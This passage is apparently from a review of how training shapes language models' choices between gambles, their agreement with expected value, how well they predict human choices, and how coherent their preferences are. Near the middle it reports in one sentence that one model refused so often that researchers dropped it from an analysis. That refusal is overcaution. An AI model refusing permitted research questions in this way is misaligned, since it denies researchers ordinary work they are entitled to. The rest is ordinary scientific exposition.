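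Three pairs of gambles also can't determine four parameters. The table gives GPT-5.1 a ρ of 0.87, which falls outside the team's own 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35. This happens because very different parameters can predict the same choices. With τ at 1,000 and payoffs scaled within each pair, ρ = 0.87 with γ = 0.81 predicts the expected-value choice at least 97% of the time in all three pairs. So does ρ = 1.33 with γ = 1.16, the combination that the team fitted to Olmo 3's thinking models, even though the first combination looks cautious and the second looks risk-seeking. An alternative version of the formula even put the human ρ at 0.04, which would mean extreme caution.

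The histories give better evidence than the stated odds that the three frontier reasoning models choose by expected value, probably because random draws create more varied comparisons. Their ρ was between 0.98 and 1.01 and their γ between 0.99 and 1.00, with narrow intervals. Their τ ranged from 100 to 1,000, compared with 0.01 to 39 for the conversational models and 7 for people. The conversational models' risk attitudes varied more here, with ρ from 0.83 to 1.57, but the formula fitted their choices poorly.

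### Histories and explanations change the choices

The "DH gap" in the paper's title is the difference between choices from descriptions and choices from histories. Every frontier model agreed less with expected value when it saw histories. The drop was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Most open reasoning models also dropped sharply, especially the smaller ones. People, by contrast, came closer to expected value when they saw histories. Models may do worse with histories because long lists of payoffs are harder to add up. Context limits don't explain the drop, since many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

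Asking for one sentence of explanation brought most models closer to expected value. Asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of this gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind of explanation than with none. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two of the open reasoning models hardly changed.

These results don't show that calculation makes choices worse. The prompt asked for a letter "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify its choice afterwards, and Ge and colleagues did not separate those answers from ones that gave the explanation first. They also stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens and dropped answers without a valid choice. Long calculations are more likely to reach that limit, so the remaining answers may come from easier or shorter attempts. The team mentions about 20 valid answers per condition, which suggests that few were missing overall, but even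 a few could matter for a particular model.

### Comparing related Qwen models

Two pairs of models from Alibaba's Qwen family each contain a general model and one trained for reasoning. With stated odds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a τ of 57 for gains and 0.01 for losses, while the tuned mathematics model of the same size had 1,000 for gains and 403 for losses. The larger Qwen3-30B models differed in the same way, with 56 for gains and 0.01 for losses in the Instruct version, and 726 and 1,000 in the Thinking version. Risk attitudes again differed little.

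When the prompt listed past outcomes instead of probabilities, Qwen3-30B-Thinking kept a high τ, at 668 for gains and 585 for losses. The mathematics model's τ fell to 7 for gains and 0.82 for losses, barely distinguishable from a conversational model's. Mathematics training was therefore enough for the model to choose decisively when the prompt gave the probabilities, but not when it had to work out the averages from a list.

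Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning explains the difference between the two groups. Their comparison of Qwen models supports this, but it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible, because the mathematics model had both extra text prediction on mathematical material and different tuning, and only finished models were compared.

### Olmo 3 after each stage

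The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main branches. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both are trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

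*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the training of the models with 7 billion parameters. Think SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct branch started from the Think SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. Its SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the reasoning removed.

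The table gives the τ that Ge and colleagues fitted at each checkpoint, with the figure for gains before the figure for losses.

| Model and latest stage | Stated odds | Histories |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B, SFT | 1,000 / 509 | 21.7 / 10.6 |
| Think 7B, DPO | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 824 |
| Think 7B, RLVR | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |
| Think 32B, SFT | 1,000 / 1,000 | 418 / 355 |
| Think 32B, DPO | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 563 |
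| Think 32B, RLVR | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 235 |
| Instruct 7B, SFT | 309 / 130 | 1.4 / 0.01 |
| Instruct 7B, DPO | 320 / 142 | 2.9 / 0.07 |
| Instruct 7B, RLVR | 215 / 121 | 4.8 / 1.3 |

With stated odds, both Think models were already decisive after SFT. Three of their four τ values were at the cap, so later training couldn't have raised them. The Instruct branch began from one of these decisive checkpoints, and its SFT lowered τ from 1,000 to 309 for gains and from 509 to 130 for losses. SFT trains a model to imitate example answers, and it went with high decisiveness when those answers contained reasoning and lower decisiveness when they didn't. This is the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison, although the two sets of examples also differ in their topics and sources.

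Ge and colleagues report no systematic effect of DPO or RLVR, but the 7B Think model's decisiveness rose sharply at DPO, from 21.7 to 1,000 for gains and from 10.6 to 824 for losses. The upper ends of the intervals for the SFT checkpoint were 30.5 and 16.0, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain the jump. The fit also improved, with the correlation between predicted and actual choices rising from 0.61 to 0.96. The 32B model already had most of its decisiveness after SFT. Plausibly, the smaller model had learned to compare stated odds but needed more training to do the longer expected-value calculation reliably.

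This DPO stage also differed considerably from training on what human raters like. Ettinger and colleagues used Delta Learning, which pairs a better answer with a worse one, and report that it improved the model's reasoning beyond what SFT achieved. Preference training was therefore part of reasoning training in the Think branch, and we can infer little from its effect here about RLHF with raters who prefer cautious or friendly answers.

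### Why the result doesn't credit reinforcement learning

With stated odds, the Think models chose decisively before they had any reinforcement learning of their own. With histories, the large change in the 7B model came one stage earlier. The Instruct model also went through RLVR but remained much less decisive. In Olmo 3, RLVR was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the pattern with stated odds. The Think models' training at this stage also included general chat, so it did not rely only on checkable answers.

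Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and R1 wrote some of the solutions that Olmo 3 imitated. R1 could have developed a habit during that training, and Olmo 3 could have learned it from R1's solutions.

The checkpoints also don't prove that SFT created the pattern, because Ge and colleagues did not test the Olmo 3 base model. The base model may already have tended somewhat to choose by expected value, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in a late phase of its text prediction training.

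It is also unclear whether the training matters by itself or only because it makes the model write out its steps. The Think models reason in writing before they answer and the Instruct models don't, so each comparison between the branches changes both the training and the written reasoning. Instruct might be less decisive because its later SFT erased a habit of choosing by expected value, or because it doesn't write out a comparison that it could still do.

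Karouzos and colleagues separated the effects of training from those of writing out the reasoning, using other tasks. They gave the 7B Think models an empty reasoning section, so that the models had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems and by 32 on harder geometry problems. The answers remained as uniform as before, measured by how far 16 answers to one prompt differed in meaning. This uniformity therefore came from training rather than from writing out the steps, which the models still had to do to maintain their accuracy.

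If gambles work the same way, a Think model without its reasoning would stay decisive but choose the better option less often. The parallel is loose, though, because giving similarly worded answers is different from consistently choosing the same option. By the end of training, the Instruct model's answers were slightly less varied than the Think model's (34% of the base model's variety, compared with 38%), but Instruct was far less decisive between gambles. In 2026, researchers tested the role of written reasoning more directly by switching thinking on and off in the same model.

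### Other gambles and other models

That result comes from only three pairs of gambles, but two studies with different tasks found much the same thing. In the earlier study, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), five models and 120 people played a version of the Cambridge Gambling Task. The player sees ten red and blue boxes, guesses whether a red or a blue box hides a coin, and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the current score. A right guess adds the bet to the score and a wrong one subtracts it.

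If the more common colour has probability p, betting a fraction f of the score on it multiplies the expected score by 1 + f(2p − 1). The expected score grows with f whenever p is above one half, so a player who maximizes it always bets the maximum, 95%. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% at all odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet more than 60%, GPT-4o mostly less than 50%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically less than 30%. All five picked the more common colour nearly every time, so they differed mainly in how much they bet.

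The reasoning models earned the highest scores and made the most consistent choices, but few people would want an adviser to bet as they did. With six red boxes and four blue, a 95% bet raises the expected score by 19% but has a 40% chance of leaving the player with only 5% of their score. A player with logarithmic utility would bet 25% at these odds, 50% at 7 to 3 and at 8 to 2, and 75% at 9 to 1. The human participants roughly followed this pattern, betting about 25% at the weakest odds and more as the odds improved. Their cautious betting was not a mistake, though they did pick the less likely colour too often.

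The second study tested more models on simpler gambles. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine tuned models even-odds gambles with amounts from £0.20 to £12. Each model made about 2,700 choices between a gamble and a guaranteed amount, each in a separate prompt. The models could use up to 20,000 tokens per answer, so the earlier study's short limit doesn't apply.

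Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and the small GPT-5-nano followed expected value closely. They gambled 94% to 99.9% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gambled 83.5% and 10.8% of the time in these two cases, and Llama 3.1 70B gambled 73.0% and 21.2% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled in either case. GPT-4o-mini gambled more than half the time even when this lost money on average.

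When the expected values were equal, eight of the nine models preferred the certain amount, gambling only 11% to 38% of the time. Someone with u(x) = x would have no preference. The five models that followed expected value most closely can naturally be described as choosing by expected value, with slight caution that decides ties. Marks and Vollberg also found little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. They did not sort the models by training, so their results support a trend among recent models but don't identify its cause.

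Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, extended the comparison to models available in November 2026. They gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, a made-up currency, and a certain amount from 5 to 15 tokens, and estimated the amount at which each model switched to the certain option. The average was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Because the amounts were whole numbers, a switching point of 9.5 means that a model gambled when offered 9 tokens and took the certain amount when offered 10, the gamble's expected value. GPT-5.6 therefore followed expected value and chose the certain option when the two were equal, like most of the models in Marks and Vollberg's study.

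The team ran this series without hidden reasoning, although some prompts asked for an explanation before the choice. Earlier GPT models' choices came closer to expected value when the models were asked to explain first or saw all the amounts together. These differences mostly shrank in newer models.

At default thinking settings, the switching points of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed across 68 rewordings, once the team excluded the most extreme fifth. Claude Opus 5, the most cautious of the leading models, shifted by nearly a token. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the team left it out of the analysis.

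Large sums made the leading models cautious too. Each gamble had equal chances of paying half or one and a half times some amount, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. At $10, GPT-5.6 switched from the gamble to a sure payment at the expected value, but at $10 million it accepted about 8% less. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 went from accepting about 5% less to about 15% less, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%. Because the gambles differ only in scale, a chooser with any power utility function would give up the same percentage at every size. The models whose percentage rose must therefore have a different kind of utility function, or none at all.

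Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of expected value at every stake in this test, although it had barely responded to expected value in the other study. So at least some models can appear to choose by expected value in one test but not in another.

### Why rewarding checkable answers could favour expected value

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers could lead models to choose gambles by expected value, even though it can't directly reward those choices. Many checkable problems require a model to pick out the numbers, combine them and report a single result. A model with a lot of practice at this may treat a choice between gambles the same way. Expected value is then the obvious answer because it requires only the numbers in the prompt, while expected utility also requires a utility function, which the prompt doesn't give.

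This habit would also make the model's choices more invariant, because multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives the same result in either order and in most wordings. It would make them more decisive too. In the S-shaped curve, mistakes become more common as the options get closer in value, but a model that calculates can rank a close pair as reliably as any other. If 98% of its calculations rank the options correctly and it always acts on the result, it picks the better option 98% of the time, whether the gap is 500 or 0.36.

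The training objective also pushes models towards decisiveness. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is set at β = 0.1, the exact solution from the first section multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10, from 1.5 to one to about 33,000 to one. Olmo 3's developers used no penalty in this stage. Supervised training on worked solutions can also teach decisiveness, since most of the examples show a calculation that leads to one answer. That would explain why the Olmo 3 Think models needed only SFT to choose decisively when the odds were stated.

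Mikaelson and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the trend across generations: newer models are more stable because they increasingly calculate the expected value and choose by it. To check this, they had two other models classify the written explanations for 13,538 choices that went against expected value, along with a sample of choices that agreed with it. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of the explanations for choices that went against it, and the stated value was rarely wrong, so the trend isn't simply due to older models being unable to do the arithmetic.

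Details of the situation in the prompt overrode the expected-value calculation less often in newer models than in older ones. In all seven model families, the newer model more often ignored the situation entirely. Among OpenAI models' choices that agreed with expected value, the share that ignored the situation rose from 35% to 93%. This evidence is suggestive, because written explanations may not reveal how a model reached its choice. It fits the idea that training taught models to act on a calculation they could already do.

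Claude Opus 5 is a capable model that does not always choose the option with the highest expected value. In one scenario, it managed a pension fund for teachers and had to choose between a steady fund and a riskier one. It calculated that the riskier fund had the higher expected return, but chose the steady one because the teachers could not easily absorb a loss. Mikaelson and colleagues do not establish what training produces the trend toward maximizing expected value or this exception to it.

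Olmo 3 would allow a cleaner test of the role of checkable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues also released RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without an SFT stage in which to imitate worked solutions. There are separate versions for mathematics, code and precise instruction following. If training on checkable mathematics is what makes models choose between gambles by expected value, the mathematics version should do so more often than both the base model and the instruction-following version. Ge and colleagues did not include these models.

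## 2026: do tuned models choose more like people, or less?

Ge and colleagues found that neither reasoning nor conversational models chose much like people, but they used only three pairs of gambles. Studies in 2026 compared models with people on a far larger scale and reported that tuning makes models less human-like. This seems to contradict *Instructed to Bias*, in which Itzhak and colleagues reported that tuning gives models human-like biases. Both findings can be true, because a model can exaggerate a human bias and still become worse at predicting what people do.

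### Predicting the choices of 208,021 people

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It covers 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, everything one participant saw, and every response they gave.

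To score a model, the team showed it a transcript up to each of the person's responses and recorded the probability p it gave to that response. The score is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. A model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. Base models have an advantage because developers train them to minimize this same measure on text.

The team compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with tuned versions of the same models. For each experiment, they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Averaged over experiments, tuned models did worse than their base models by a d of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models tuned to process images. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison, but the differences were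 small. Psychologists conventionally call even a d of 0.2 a small effect.

The gap widened with each generation of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the tuned models may not have become worse in absolute terms. The trend comes from only one developer's models.

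The prompt format doesn't explain the gap. The main results use plain transcripts, and tuned models did even worse with the chat format they were trained on. Telling the models a participant's age, gender, nationality and other details made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

Many of the "instruction-tuned" models have had preference training too, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages.

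### How a bias can grow while predictions get worse

The two questions from the first section show how these results fit together. Suppose 80% of people take the $3,000 when it is certain and 35% take it at long odds, as Kahneman and Tversky reported. The table scores six imaginary models on these questions in three ways. The bias score measures the direction and size of an average shift. The average of −ln p and the share of correct guesses measure how well a model predicts individual responses. The last column measures agreement with expected value, the normative answer here.

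| Model | Takes $3,000 if certain | Takes $3,000 at long odds | Bias score | Average −ln p | Likeliest answer matches the person | Agrees with expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as people | 80% | 35% | 0.45 | 0.57 | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Weakly biased | 60% | 45% | 0.15 | 0.63 | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Exaggerated | 99% | 5% | 0.94 | 1.01 | 72.5% | 48% |
| Overcautious | 99% | 60% | 0.39 | 0.85 | 57.5% | 20.5% |
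| Expected value | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2.26 | 42.5% | 98% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the weakly biased model is a base model and tuning turns it into the exaggerated one. Its bias score rises from 0.15 to 0.94, so by Itzhak and colleagues' test, tuning would have amplified a human bias. But the model also gets worse at predicting people's choices. Its average log loss rises from 0.63 to 1.01, while a coin toss would score 0.69. In the sure-money question, one person in five takes the gamble, but the exaggerated model gives that choice a probability of only 1%, so each such person adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the total before averaging.

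Tuning often makes models more decisive, so Binz and colleagues checked whether this could explain their result. If tuning only pushed a model's probabilities towards 0% and 100%, its likeliest answer would stay the same and would match people's just as often, as happens with the weakly biased and exaggerated models. But on a subset of experiments with fixed options, tuned models' likeliest answers matched people's less often than base models' did. Binz and colleagues conclude that greater decisiveness can't be the only cause. Tuning must also have changed which answers the models favour.

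This is also compatible with a growing bias, as the overcautious model shows. Its bias score of 0.39 is much closer to the human score of 0.45 than the weakly biased model's 0.15 is. But it predicts people's choices less accurately than the weakly biased model on both measures, because when the odds of winning are long, it usually chooses the $3,000 option, while most people choose the $4,000 gamble.

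Human-likeness is also different from irrationality. Choosing by coin toss is irrational but doesn't show the human bias, and GPT-3 was inconsistent in the two-stage game in the opposite direction to people. On tasks where most people choose well, a model becomes more human-like as its choices improve.

### Gambles and games

Binz and colleagues found the decline in every domain of Psych-201, including risky choice, economic games, and choices between money now and money later. It was largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics (how people use and understand language). For reasoning, they suggest that base models pick up people's rules of thumb from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

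Another study found that tuning improves predictions of people's choices between gambles. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models. They correlated the probability each model gave to an option with people's choices, then counted how often each type of model had the higher correlation in its pair. They excluded pairs in which either model put an average of less than 80% of its probability on the allowed answers, or in which both models predicted people's choices poorly.

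| Task | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two gambles | 28 | 62 |

The multi-round games covered bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two classic games of cooperation and coordination, with 10,050 human decisions in total. The gamble test used 1,001 problems, each answered by about 30 people.

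Part of the disagreement about gambles may come from the measures, because correlation barely penalizes exaggeration. For example, a model might give an option a 99% probability where 80% of people choose it, and 5% where 35% do. It would score well on correlation because it ranks the two questions correctly, but badly on −ln p.

The other likely reason is that in Psych-201 the model is given everything the participant has done so far, while Shapira and colleagues presented each gamble on its own. In the first round of their bargaining game, before the players had any history, the tuned model won 61 comparisons and the base model 32. From the second round on, the base model won 82 and the tuned model 4. Negotiation and persuasion showed the same reversal. Tuned models may therefore be better at predicting what people typically do with a new problem, but worse at learning a particular person's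 habits from earlier choices. Scoring the gambles in Psych-201 with and without the earlier choices would test this directly.

Shapira and colleagues suggest instead that tuning shifts models towards how people ought to choose. For the one-shot games, they compared the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The average correlation was 0.41 for tuned models and 0.28 for base models. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, so by moving towards it the tuned models also moved towards people. In games with several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and build reputations, and the equilibrium predicts their choices less well.

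This explanation is less certain for gambles. Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuned models do better there because they understand the structure of the decision and follow instructions, which could improve predictions without any shift towards expected value. Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the tuned models' losses elsewhere, because base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt explicitly asked what a human would do.

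### Newer models and classic questions

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that newer models answered some questions more like people do and others less so. They took 16 questions from classic psychology experiments. Six concern preferences, such as attitudes to losses, unknown odds and delayed rewards. The other 10 concern beliefs, such as whether a small sample is as reliable as a large one, and have correct answers based on logic, statistics or known facts.

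The team asked 12 models each question 100 times. They tested three models from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families: an older model, a newer large model, and a newer model labelled as smaller. They classified each answer as rational, human-like (the most common human mistake), or neither.

One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a certain gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final outcomes, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain gain in the first part and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B chose the certain option in both parts every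 time. The first three models therefore failed a test of invariance, even though both parts were in the same prompt.

The table shows how the shares of rational and human-like answers changed, in percentage points, after adjusting for differences between families.

| Comparison | Questions | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer large models against older ones | Preferences | −23 | +27 |
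| Newer large models against older ones | Beliefs | +41 | −33 |
| Newer large models against newer smaller ones | Preferences | −33 | +22 (not significant) |
| Newer large models against newer smaller ones | Beliefs | +24 | −16 |

The split is clearest for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and rational answers to all 10 belief questions. But there were only six preference questions, and the pattern doesn't hold for all of them. None of the four newer large models ever gave a human-like answer to the question about how people weigh small probabilities.

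The scoring also counts only caution as rational in the two-part question. Someone who likes risk and gambles both times is coherent, but the team scored that answer as "neither". Every option is worth $1,500 on average, so someone who chooses by expected value is indifferent in both parts, and even the human pattern doesn't strictly contradict expected value. Still, indifference doesn't easily explain 100 identical switches.

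Bini and colleagues compared model versions and sizes, not training stages. They conjecture that newer models answer preference questions more like people because developers rely increasingly on RLHF. But they tested no base models, and they say all 12 models had RLHF. The newer models also had different designs and usually more training data.

A simpler explanation for the split is that belief questions have correct answers, which a developer can reward, and most preference questions don't. The models may also have recognized the questions. Textbooks give the correct answers to famous belief questions, but for preference questions they mostly report what people choose. The result of one attempt to reduce bias fits this explanation. On three of the preference questions, the team gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described.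 The share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points.

These models date from 2022 to 2024, before reasoning models became common, so the trend on preference questions may not have continued. The study doesn't contradict Psych-201. A model that gives the majority's answer 100 times out of 100 counts as fully human-like in this study, but it would predict everyone in the minority badly.

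### The training target sets the direction

Tuning does not inherently make a model less human-like. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by fine-tuning the base model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, which contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning and computed the loss only on the participants' responses. Unlike in instruction tuning, the examples showed what people did rather than how a good assistant would answer.

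The average −ln p on participants left out of the training fell from 0.58 for the base model to 0.44 for Centaur. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to people's actual responses rose from 56% to 64%. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (Binz et al., 2024), lists the scores for individual tasks.

| Task | Centaur | Base Llama | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
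| Gambles, from the choices13k dataset | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gambles, from the CPC18 dataset | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Money now or money later | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

For the gambles, the specialized model is a version of prospect theory with one set of parameters for everyone. Much of Centaur's lead over it comes from having each person's earlier choices as input. When the team gave Centaur each choice separately, on choices13k and on a task where people choose between money now and money later, it only matched the specialized models. The earlier version also tested three Llama models that other developers had tuned for purposes such as following instructions and reasoning, and none predicted people better than the base model.

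Centaur's advantage carried over to tasks in Psych-201 that were not in its training data, where its predictions were better by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). That is about twice the loss from reasoning training, though the estimate is imprecise. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. The objection matters for theories of the mind, but less for whether tuning can make a model's choices resemble people's.

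Reinforcement learning can also train a model to predict human choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who used it on data about people's risky choices and found that the model's written reasoning contributed to the accuracy of its predictions.

Preference training usually has a different target, and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this moves a model away from people. Suppose a model already chooses the certain $3,000 in 80% of cases, as people do. The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of that choice by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is how much higher the cautious answer scores. If Δr is 1 and β is 0.5, the probability of that choice rises to 97%. If raters prefer the gamble by the same amount, it falls to 35%. In both cases the model no longer matches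 people, even though people supplied both the choices and the ratings. It would still match them only if the reward scored both answers equally.

If the starting model doesn't match people, preference training can correct it fully only when

r(x, y) = β × ln(p(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + c.

Here p(y) is the share of people who give answer y to prompt x, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for it, and c is the same for every answer to that prompt. The reward would have to measure exactly how much the model underestimates each answer. Yuan and colleagues looked for this pattern in three preference datasets and found only a weak relationship, which disappeared or reversed when they compared answers of similar length.

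They also tested the argument by training models on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Models trained with equal weight on every answer predicted new human answers best. Giving more weight to popular answers made the predictions worse, and so did giving more weight to unpopular ones or assigning the same weights at random. DPO also made predictions worse in models that the team had first fitted to the human answers. These experiments used written explanations rather than choices between gambles, but the mathematics is the same for both.

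So far, training on human behaviour has not made models better on every measure. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on economic games, personality surveys and other tasks. General-purpose models predicted the average response better but underestimated how much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data captured more of that variety but often did worse at predicting individuals. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, both tuned assistants, stood out overall, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether tuning helped or hurt them without access to their base models. Huang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on more varied behavioural data could improve both kinds of prediction.

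If this kind of training succeeded completely, the model would not be coherent, because it would reproduce the certainty effect and people's other habits.

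## 2025 to 2026: choices that arithmetic cannot settle

A model that multiplies payoffs by probabilities can choose coherently between gambles without having any other stable preferences. That calculation doesn't help it decide whether a kayak is better than a pet parrot, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. If a model's answers to such questions are consistent, something other than arithmetic must be responsible. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that the majority choices of tuned models mostly follow a single ranking. The strength of a model's preferences is much less stable.

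### One ranking for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and averaged the results. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to choose which pairs to ask about, concentrating on those whose outcomes seemed close in value.

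They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread s(x). The fitted model assumes that the chooser draws a utility for each outcome from a bell curve with that average and spread, and takes the higher one. This gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the σ of earlier sections. If two outcomes are one unit apart and both have a spread of 0.5, the better one wins 92% of the time.

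The team checked how often the utilities predicted the majority choice in pairs left out of the fitting. Predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam. These models were also more decisive and had fewer preference cycles, which occurred in fewer than 1% of random trios for the largest models. Their utility for a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

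Fitted utilities also predict the choices of newer models well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting for seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and never less than 88.9%.

However, cycles can become rarer just because a model becomes more decisive. Suppose a model prefers A to B and B to C 75% of the time each, and A to C 90% of the time. One utility function with some noise explains all three figures, but if we draw one answer for each pair, the answers form a cycle 11% of the time, compared with 25% for coin tosses. If every utility gap becomes 2.7 times as large relative to the noise, the figures rise to 95%, 95% and 99.7%, and cycles occur only 0.5% of the time, although the ranking is the same.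 Many of the outcomes are also so far apart in value that they are unlikely to form a cycle, such as a kayak, $500,000 and a devastating asteroid.

Most models failed Seror's moral questions, which were harder in this respect because the answers on each list were so similar. Even the seven models that passed may not have had strong moral preferences. Their estimated ideal answers lay between 2.2 and 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 5, so they might have passed just by tending to pick answers near the middle.

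### No comparison with base models

Mazeika and colleagues tested only chat or instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show whether tuning made models more coherent. The rise in coherence with capability comes from comparing tuned models of different sizes and generations. The team also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggested overlapping pretraining text as the reason. Testing base models would help check this explanation.

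They did compare one model before and after extra training, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. The training changed the model's preferences, and its agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the model did not act on its preferences more often. It named its highest-utility option in 30.0% of open questions after the training, down from 36.6%.

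*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) starts from a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and applies supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in different sequences. Most of the base model's agreement scores were close to 0.5, so it had no strong preference between the two groups being compared. However, these scores measure which way a model leans, and a model with weak leanings could still have a consistent ranking.

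### A stricter test than the absence of cycles

If a model's choices all come from one utility function with steady noise, the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. A model that usually chooses A over B and B over C should therefore choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. The chooser in the earlier example picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. It passes the weak version that Song and colleagues tested but misses the strong one by 30 percentage points.

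Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied the strong version to seven open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The team used four wordings, showed each pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

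Even a chooser with a single ranking will sometimes appear to violate strong stochastic transitivity, because a limited number of answers gives only rough estimates of the probabilities. The team therefore built a null model, a simulated chooser with one ranking whose answers depart from it only by chance. They calculated each item's average win rate against all the others, then fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' averages into the probability that one beats the other. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell. They used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, each with as many comparisons as the real data, and measured how far each set fell short of strong stochastic transitivity.

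The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, made circular choices. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

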